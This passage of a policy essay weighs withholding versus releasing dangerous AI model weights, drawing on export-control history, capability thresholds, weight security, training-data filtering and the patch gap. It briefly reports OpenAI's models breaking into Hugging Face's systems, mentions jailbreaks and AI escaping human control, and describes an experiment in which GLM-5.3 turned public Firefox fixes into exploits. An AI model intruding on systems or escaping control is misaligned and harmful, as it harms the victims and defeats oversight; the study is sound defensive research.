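or about 26 per cent. For all six to have an 80 per cent chance of holding out for the year, each one's chance of releasing would have to be below 4 per cent.

This problem remains even when everyone has good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want to do what is best, but who each make some error in judging the danger. The member who underestimates the danger most will act first, so the more members there are, the more likely someone is to act when the group would be right not to.

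In 2019 the groups that could replicate GPT-2 consulted OpenAI and one another about whether to release it. Several held back, which is why the full model stayed out of public reach for as long as it did. Two students outside that consensus were enough to end it by releasing their own replica. Gokaslan and colleagues defended the release partly on the ground that many others could do the same. Every other group with the model could have made that argument, which was true once the replica was public.

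The same numbers show how long it is worth holding back. Suppose one of the six withholds its model for a time *T*, while the other five release at a combined rate *λ*. The delay that the first developer adds is, on average,

*expected delay* = (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / *λ*

A 20 per cent chance over a year corresponds to a rate of 0.22 per year, so *λ* is about 1.12 for five developers. Withholding the model for two weeks adds almost the full two weeks. Withholding it for a year adds 7.2 months, a second year adds another 2.4, and withholding it permanently adds 10.8 months in total. The rates are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the other five developers already have the capability. Withholding adds more time if the developer is well ahead, because its rivals first have to catch up.

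Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government could restrict several leading developers at once. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts thought in July that regulation might change soon. But Xi Jinping has backed open weights, and the new American framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

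### Lasting control, a short delay or open release

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments do with fissile material. It proposes tracking advanced chips and stopping smuggling, protecting model weights from theft, and having companies build in safeguards against malicious use. The argument has two strong points. A single biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people, so a policy that stops most attempts may not be enough. And rival great powers can cooperate on this, since none of them wants terrorists to have such a weapon.

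Toner accepts the danger but thinks the comparison with uranium fails, because the computing needed for a fixed AI capability keeps falling. If the uranium needed for a bomb kept falling in the same way, inspectors would have to track ever smaller amounts, until anyone with a large enough plot of land became a suspect because of the traces in the soil. Chip controls also can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

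The nuclear record supports Hendrycks and colleagues only where a physical choke point exists. No criminal group is known to have built a nuclear weapon in 81 years, but model weights are more like the encryption program PGP, which spread abroad within days despite American encryption controls. The nuclear comparison works better for the materials an attacker would need after getting advice from a model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders, and this screening remains useful after a model leaks. Chip controls may also provide some time before a capability becomes cheap.

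Toner would use a limited delay to prepare for the capability's spread. Part of the appeal is that developers have already achieved delays of months. A limited delay also leaves room for agreement, since Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation only want open releases to come a year or two later. But a delay helps little if nobody uses it to prepare. IBM had strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis long before outsiders discovered the attack, whereas the detector OpenAI produced during its nine-month GPT-2 delay was not reliable enough to use alone. Toner also concedes that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, and doubts that it would work against AI systems that escape human control.

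Detecting a danger earlier can give people more time to prepare without withholding model weights for longer. Toner recommends forecasting and trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous work. In 2025, Toner thought there had already been warning of models that could help novices make known pathogens. That warning may have been early, since a trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no clear benefit to novices in completing the central laboratory tasks. Starting early on vaccines and protective equipment is still useful because they also help against natural epidemics.

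Supporters of open release argue that secrecy mainly hurts the people who follow the rules. The best recent example is Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai makes a similar case for small security teams and volunteer programmers, whom developers seldom choose as partners. It reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 critical or high-risk ones.

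Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Closed models also have weak safeguards. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, but those companies can fix them for every user at once. The Hugging Face case also supports creating a better way to identify defenders, which would have solved Hugging Face's problem without anyone publishing weights.

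The research and competition arguments for releasing weights are stronger. Outsiders can examine and modify an open-weight model in ways that no hosted service allows, and customers can keep using it if the developer or its government later decides to withdraw access. European politicians described the American order on Fable 5 as a "kill switch". Earlier restrictions also harmed research and competition. The wartime secrecy orders on patents held back later inventions, and British machine-makers and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors that faced no such controls.

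Based on this record, the best general policy is to delay releasing capabilities that are new and dangerous, and to release those that are already widely available. The difficult case is a capability that will take many years to defend against, as may be true in biology. A delay of a few months would achieve little there, and permanent control of the weights would probably fail too.

### How hard the weights are to steal

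A decision to keep the weights closed holds only against people who cannot steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed 38 kinds of attack on a developer and proposed five levels of security:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
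| 4 | The ordinary operations of leading state intelligence services |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues judged that the highest security level was not yet achievable and that reaching it would take years of work and help from governments. The measures they list include keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored places, giving very few people access, and having outsiders test the defences. These precautions slow research and make it harder to serve customers for as long as they are in place.

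The size of the weights file gives the developer some protection against theft over a network. GLM-5.3's weights fill about 750 gigabytes, so copying them from servers that could send out only one megabyte a second would take almost nine days. The most compressed version is 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, and would still take two and a half days. The file's size does not protect against an insider who carries the weights out on a disk.

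A developer at the third level might keep its weights from criminals until someone publishes an equivalent model, but a rival state might steal them within weeks. That may be acceptable if the developer is worried about a novice with a chatbot, because the state would not want to publish what it stole. If the developer is worried about the rival state, withholding the weights from the public will achieve little without much better security.

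### Training a model without the dangerous parts

A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. If this works, the developer can publish the weights without waiting.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million *tokens*, or word fragments, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information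 in a user's prompt, so someone with a good search tool could supply some of the missing knowledge.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. This removed medical knowledge with less damage to the models' other knowledge, and it worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. But the filtered model had fewer than two billion weights, and the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions.

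Filtering training data is less secure when the excluded data are public and the dataset is small. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (James Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on sequences from such viruses restored some of the missing ability.

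Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered some hazardous material on chemical and biological weapons out of the training data. To test the larger model, its staff then trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's own threshold for high capability, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. Such a test measures what a determined user could do with the weights, which matters more when deciding whether to withhold them than whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests. It doesn't account for better training methods that appear after the release.

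Filtering dangerous material out of training data suits biology better than hacking. Making a pathogen requires specialised knowledge that most users never ask about, but finding and exploiting software flaws requires the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. Z.ai built GLM-5.3's hacking skill by having an existing model practise in post-training, so removing texts about hacking from the original training data might have made little difference. Filtering also protects the public only until another developer publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

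## Setting and revising capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability or computing power at which extra safeguards or controls apply. Developers use thresholds to decide which models to withhold, and regulators use them to decide which to inspect. Thresholds go out of date as technology improves. The best-documented example is the American limit on the power of exported computers, which the government raised seven times in ten years.

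### The limit on exported computers

In 1985 the Commerce Department stopped licensing exports of the first personal computers, because factories around the world were making millions of them and nobody could track where they went. It kept its controls on powerful machines, which could help a rival design nuclear weapons, break codes or find submarines. From the early 1990s officials measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence above a set number. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the changes in that number for Congress:

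| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

From 1996 on, these limits are those for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000. The limit roughly doubled every year over the decade.

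Officials kept raising the limit mainly because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. A lower licensing limit of 12.5 MTOPS, still in force in the early 1990s, covered a common office machine, according to Washington Monthly. By the middle of 1993, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers of up to 200 MTOPS, which would have counted as supercomputers under the 1992 rule. That year an employee of Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, asked President Clinton to lift the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. Buyers could also get more computing power by linking several smaller machines into a cluster. Outdated limits also wasted inspectors' time. In 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 checks on exported computers were overdue, some of them on machines that no longer needed a licence.

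The 2002 increase may have come too early. The law required the president to show that foreign companies sold computers of the newly permitted power, and to assess the computers' military uses and effect on national security. The White House named ten companies that it said would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. Congress's auditors contacted all ten and found only one making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002). The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability.

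The State Department replied that the mistake did not matter, because a buyer could get the same power from a cluster. But a Defense Department analysis had concluded a few months earlier that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine. Each department was probably right about some military calculations, which is why the law required information about uses as well as sales.

The unit of measurement also became outdated. The MTOPS formula counted calculations on short, imprecise numbers, which inflated chips' scores. In 2006 the government switched to a measure based on high-precision arithmetic, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains.

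### When a limit makes sense

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study to find a less arbitrary way of setting the limit. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls on computers make sense only if some dangerous use requires a powerful computer, a hostile country has the skill to benefit from that use, and governments can control the machine. A country that cannot manufacture a modern fighter, for example, gains little from a computer that can design one.

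These conditions give a range for the limit:

*A* ≤ *limit* ≤ *D*

*A* is the most computing power that a hostile country already has or can easily buy. *D* is the power needed for the least demanding dangerous use still out of that country's reach. A limit below *A* burdens honest sellers without stopping anyone, and a limit above *D* allows sales of enough power for that dangerous use. If no dangerous use needs more than *A*, a limit serves no purpose.

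For the middle of 1995, Goodman and colleagues put *A* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research tasks that required about 7,000 MTOPS or more, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, that required about 10,000 or more. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore made sense that year. But they expected *A* to reach 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put both groups within reach of any buyer. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year, and noted that officials had previously put off reviews until pressure from industry built up.

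By 1995, controls could no longer prevent some dangerous uses of computers. Engineers had designed the American F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), about a fifth of the performance that anyone could then buy.

The government set its 1996 limit for civilian buyers at 7,000, the top of the range. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the study lacked evidence that less powerful computers were uncontrollable, and had not examined how hostile countries would use them. The second objection is more serious, because Goodman and colleagues had estimated *D* by asking American practitioners for the smallest computer that would do their job. A foreign team with no alternative might have accepted a slower one, so the true *D* could have been lower.

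### Satellite images and the three-year limit

American regulations for private imaging satellites include the availability test. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses these satellites, used to attach permanent conditions to protect military secrets. By 2020 it was forbidding American companies to take radar images sharper than half a metre, while foreign companies sold them at 24 centimetres. A 2019 draft rule would have sorted satellites by risk. The final rule dropped that idea because, as NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) explains, restricting an American supplier did little good if a foreign one sold the same images, however dangerous they were.

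NOAA now sorts satellites by who else sells similar images. If customers can get them from a supplier outside NOAA's control, the American satellite needs to meet only basic conditions. If the only other suppliers are American, the government can also order all of them to stop taking or distributing certain images during a crisis. If nobody else sells them, the government may add temporary conditions written for that satellite. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) lists 74 licences in the first group, 1 in the second and 22 in the third.

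The rule defines "available" as "readily and consistently obtainable" by someone other than a government. For example, India's Cartosat-3 took sharper black-and-white images than any satellite on NOAA's list, but NOAA did not count it because customers could rarely get the images. This definition would have prevented the Itanium mistake.

The temporary conditions last one year, starting when the satellite produces images that the government can evaluate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) allows two one-year extensions. After that, the secretary of defense or the secretary of state must personally ask for more time and justify it. The government is supposed to use those years to find other ways of protecting its secrets.

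The first set of conditions reached the three-year limit in July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them and kept a few at the defense secretary's request, which the secretary must renew every year, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023) reports that the radar company Umbra could then sell images as sharp as 16 centimetres.

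These conditions ended even where no competitor had caught up. Ending them after three years is reasonable if that is enough time to hide a military base from a better camera. The same rule would work poorly for a danger that takes ten years to defend against, unless the official who can extend the conditions knows how much progress the defences have made.

### Frontier targets and fixed targets in AI

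Goodman and colleagues' test applies to AI if *A* means the ability of the best model the actor can already get and run, which for most attackers is an open-weight model. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview passed the test for browser exploits from April 2026 until late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. A restriction on the newer and stronger Mythos 5 would still have passed.

Each dangerous capability needs its own test. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that even the best models of mid-2025 did not make novices competent in a biology laboratory, so *A* may still have been below *D* for that use even after it had passed *D* for some kinds of hacking.

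In AI, both ends of the range move, because the computation needed for a given ability falls and actors' budgets may grow. Whether governments can control the technology also changes. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trying to deny others a technology that is almost entirely software will probably fail, and that denying others any technology gets harder as it spreads.

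Toner separates two aims, watching the most advanced models (*frontier targets*) and keeping one dangerous ability from spreading (*fixed-capability targets*). A single threshold cannot serve both, because the first aim needs a threshold that rises over time and the second needs one that falls. Suppose the largest training runs use four times as much computation each year, while the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third. After two years, a threshold meant to catch only the largest runs should be 16 times higher, and one meant to catch the original dangerous ability should be one-ninth as high.

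Some people argue that only the frontier matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this defense will work in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparing for an ability to spread.

### Limits on training computation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

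Such limits are practical. A developer can predict the number before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the size and running time of the computing cluster. No test of a finished model gives such early warning. But the number says less about danger each year. If a capability first took *C* operations, the legal limit is *L*, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* a year, developers can build it below the limit after

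*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln *r*

If a capability first took 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 10^26 and *r* is 3, this period is ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years. With the European limit of 10^25, it is ln 50 / ln 3, or about 3.6 years.

This has already happened at a lower level of ability. GPT-4 took about twice as much computing power to train as the threshold in the EU AI Act. DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher, took about a third of the threshold amount and came out in December 2024, eight months before the Act's duties for such models began.

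As training budgets grow, a fixed limit also covers more models that add nothing to the danger. Raising the limit, as American officials did with MTOPS, would exempt those models, but also more of the dangerous ones. Cutting it to a third each year would keep pace with the danger but soon cover small developers and university laboratories.

Compute limits can also miss improvements from further training of an existing model. GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 869 hacking tasks in ExploitGym, while GLM-5.3, which differs only in its post-training, solved 105, according to Z.ai figures that the Italian site noze relays in *GLM-5.3*. The European and Californian limits count later training towards a model's total compute, but unless post-training took a large share of that total, both versions would fall on the same side of any limit.

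Legislators expected some of these problems. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, and it can change the limit itself. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions starting in 2027. Both arrangements depend on officials acting before industry or an accident forces them to.

Fixed thresholds cause the same problem in export controls on AI chips. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how these limits become outdated as the market changes and need repeated adjustment, and it discusses a sliding scale based on performance as an alternative. A scale that moved with the best chips would suit a government that wants to preserve a lead, but it would not stop a rival from gaining a given capability.

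Limits on computation therefore work best as a first filter, to decide which developers must test their models for danger.

### Thresholds based on dangerous abilities

The leading American developers define their main thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for help with new kinds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model at the "high" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm,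 and needs safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI always compared new models with the latest ones on the market, each release might add only a little to the one before, and no model would ever cross the threshold. A developer needs a fixed baseline to measure the total danger society has to prepare for, and a moving one, like NOAA's, to judge how much of that danger withholding the model could still prevent.

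Test results depend heavily on testing conditions. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, measures whether a model can trigger known software flaws when given one of four levels of background information. In results quoted by noze, the same model succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time with the least information and 17.1 per cent with the most. A threshold of 10 per cent is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the level. The tester should give the model at least as much help as a capable attacker could, or the threshold will trigger too late.

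Tests also have to be frequent. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a large jump in measured ability, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2, so a developer that tested only every six months would have missed the change.

### When a rival has already released the capability

Companies have also written down what they might do if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its own requirements in that case, but it must rigorously confirm that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

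Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Google DeepMind has no equally specific clause, but its 2025 framework says that some of its precautions will protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

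The case for such clauses is the same as NOAA's. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, refusals by OpenAI or Anthropic stop few of them but still hinder defenders. Fable 5's stricter classifier, for example, blocked more harmless requests. A company that keeps expensive safeguards may also lose customers to a competitor, leaving more people using a product that has none. Requiring a public announcement is also better than letting companies lower their standards quietly.

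But a second AI model can add more danger than a second satellite. A buyer who already has a photograph of a base gains little from another company's photograph of it, while a second model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at the steps where the first one fails. Small increases also compound, so if five developers each raised the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent and dismissed that as negligible, the total would rise by more than a quarter.

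OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's prevents a complete race to the bottom, since the least careful developer cannot use the clause. But it still allows every other developer to weaken its safeguards almost to that developer's level. If the competitor has published its model's weights, users can remove the safeguards altogether, so nearly any protection would count as stronger.

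The companies also judge for themselves whether the clause applies, which gives them too much discretion because they profit if it does. Under the satellite rule, the Commerce Department makes that decision after consulting the Defense and State Departments. A company could come closer to this by asking a government institute such as CAISI or AISI, which already compares open-weight and closed models, to confirm that the competitor's model is equivalent. Relaxing a safeguard can be justified if the institute confirms this and the company relaxes it only for the ability that has spread.

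### A procedure for revising a restriction

Whoever imposes a restriction should write down on the first day how it will end. A workable plan has four parts.

**A review date.** The hazard rate gives a reasonable one. If a restriction fails at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance that it has failed reaches 20 per cent after

*t* = −ln 0.8 / *λ*

At the earlier illustrative rate of 1.5 a year, the review interval is 54 days. At 0.2 a year, it is about 13 months, close to the annual review that Goodman and colleagues wanted for computers. The 20 per cent figure is a choice, and it should be lower for more dangerous capabilities. If nobody justifies an extension by the review date, the restriction should lapse, as the satellite conditions do. For a danger as severe as a biological weapon, it is safer to keep the restriction until somebody justifies ending it.

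The plan should include an availability test that specifies the ability, the actor, the most the actor could spend and how close a substitute has to come. NOAA treats two radar systems as comparable if their information densities are within 25 per cent of each other. By that standard, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits but did not match Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. On tasks that required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 times and Mythos Preview 6 times. That difference is outside the margin, but there were too few successes to be conclusive, so the tester would need to run more tests. Before testing an open-weight model, the tester should remove its safeguards, since an attacker would.

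The plan should name the events that bring the review forward, such as a rival announcing a comparable model, somebody stealing the weights, or a new training method making older models much more capable. It should also specify who watches for these events and how many days they have to respond. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before its weights were due, so a reviewer who waited for the download would have lost two weeks. An announcement should start the availability test but not end the restriction, because announced products can arrive late or not at all, as happened with most Itanium servers.

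When a capability has spread, the developer can open its own version to more defenders, keep the safeguards that place little burden on honest users, such as monitoring for misuse and banning accounts, and move the strict limit up to the next ability that attackers do not yet have. In September 2026, a developer in Anthropic's position could have relaxed its limits on browser exploits at the level of Mythos Preview and kept them for what only Mythos 5 could do. If the danger is still too great to accept, the control has to move to something that remains scarce. In biology, that could mean screening DNA orders, because a copied model cannot supply DNA.

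## Scheduling defences before a restriction ends

A restriction gives defenders time, which helps only if they finish their work before it runs out. They can check in advance by comparing two sums:

*time available* = *advance warning* + *lag*

*time needed* = *building the defence* + *deploying it*

Advance warning is the time between the first solid sign that a capability is coming and its first demonstration. The lag is the time from that demonstration until the attackers in question can use the capability. For a criminal group, the lag usually ends when somebody publishes an equivalent open-weight model. Toner's adaptation buffer includes only the lag, so good forecasting gives defenders extra time before the buffer begins.

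Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters give two months' warning that a closed AI model will be able to attack a common type of industrial controller, and that open-weight models catch up five months after that model. Defenders then have seven months from the warning until open-weight models can carry out the attack. If manufacturers need three months to write fixes and factories need another six to install them, the work takes nine months. Defenders must either start two months before the warning or protect the factories with stopgaps for the two months after open-weight models catch up.

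Some of the work can start before a warning because it doesn't depend on what the threat turns out to be. A factory can list its controllers and rehearse updating them at any time, which would shorten the six months of installation.

If the factories install the fixes at an even rate, two thirds will have them when the restriction ends, despite the two-month shortfall. The remaining third will probably include the factories with the fewest technical staff, which are also the easiest to attack.

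The lag is the least certain of the four numbers. If the lag is three months, the shortest recent estimate for open-weight models, the defenders in this example would be four months late, but if it is ten months, the longest estimate, they would be three months early. A planner who uses the median lag will be late about half the time, so it is safer to assume a short lag when the danger is serious.

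### Why deployment is slow

One team can write a fix, but everyone who uses the software has to install it. Many open-source programs are components of other products, whose makers must each release their own update. Hospitals and factories test an update before installing it, because a faulty one could stop their work. Some older devices cannot receive updates.

AI speeds up finding software flaws much more than the steps that follow. Anthropic said in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. People still had to check each flaw, report it and write the fix. Several maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, business customers using a publicly available Claude model had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working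 on their own code.

AI can write fixes too, but somebody has to review them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws.

Defenders also need more permission than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks would probably grow faster than automated defences (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A company is accountable for what happens when it lets an AI system change its servers, whereas an attacker loses little if a tool crashes someone else's.

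Even the software industry's normal timetable for disclosing flaws barely fits inside a five-month lag. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after the fix if the fix comes sooner. If the supplier takes the full 90 days, its users have until about day 135 to install the fix. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the slowest permitted timetable, any flaw reported more than eight days after the announcement would still have been in its waiting period when criminals could download a comparable model.

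Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut that period to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). This pressures suppliers to write fixes faster, but doesn't by itself make users install them faster. If a supplier misses the deadline, attackers get the details before anyone has a fix.

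### What Project Glasswing had fixed by August

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview, so most defenders had no advance warning and had only the lag in which to prepare. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

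In October, Anthropic reported a much larger total of at least 129,000 flaws that partners had verified between April and July, according to The Hacker News. The company has not published how many of these the partners fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting the fixes to Anthropic's public list.

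In the open-source part, fixes lagged far behind discoveries:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | Over 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The September count, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), is the closest in date to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. At that point, maintainers had fixed about 1.6 per cent of the possible flaws.

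From May to November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three a day. At that rate, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no more arrived.

Not all of those reports need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, and some of these are bound to be wrong. Outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers have been harder to convince. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by many other programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. It also reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

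The number of fixes is also uncertain. Anthropic's itemised public ledger listed 202 fixes in early September, less than half the figure on its dashboard. By November the ledger listed 217 and the dashboard showed 629. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so both counts could be too low. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and competes for the same customers' attention, but Anthropic has not fully explained the difference between the two counts.

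The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that the public had to take Anthropic's word for the rest (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses the second complaint, because Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding when it commits to reporting it, and anyone can later check that the details match the fingerprint.

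Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had fixed by then, out of 530 serious ones reported, so the typical time must be much longer. Glasswing seems to have gone best where a partner, such as Mozilla, owned the code and could update users' software automatically. It went worst in volunteer projects, whose code ends up in other people's products. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

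### The patch gap

The *patch gap* is the time between a software fix becoming public and reaching users. During that time, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Open-source projects routinely have patch gaps because anyone can read a change to the code before the next version ships. Turning a published fix into an attack used to take skill and weeks of work.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model received only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

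It succeeded against all six, at about $1,000 in computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted the model blocked the work. In total, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test system, and a criminal group would have to repeat some of that preparation. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome, but every attack on it failed.

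The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. They caution that the failure against Chrome is weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better model or better instructions might succeed.

The experiment shows a risk of finding flaws quickly. Until users installed them, the fixes that Glasswing produced could also help attackers exploit the flaws, and by late August anyone could download a model able to use fixes this way. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to make use of a fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public one. Companies that keep their code secret have some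 protection, but perhaps not for long, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can examine a compiled Windows program and work out what a fix changed.

### From October's disclosures to December's warning

In October, suppliers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". The best-known case was PHP2Shell. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026).

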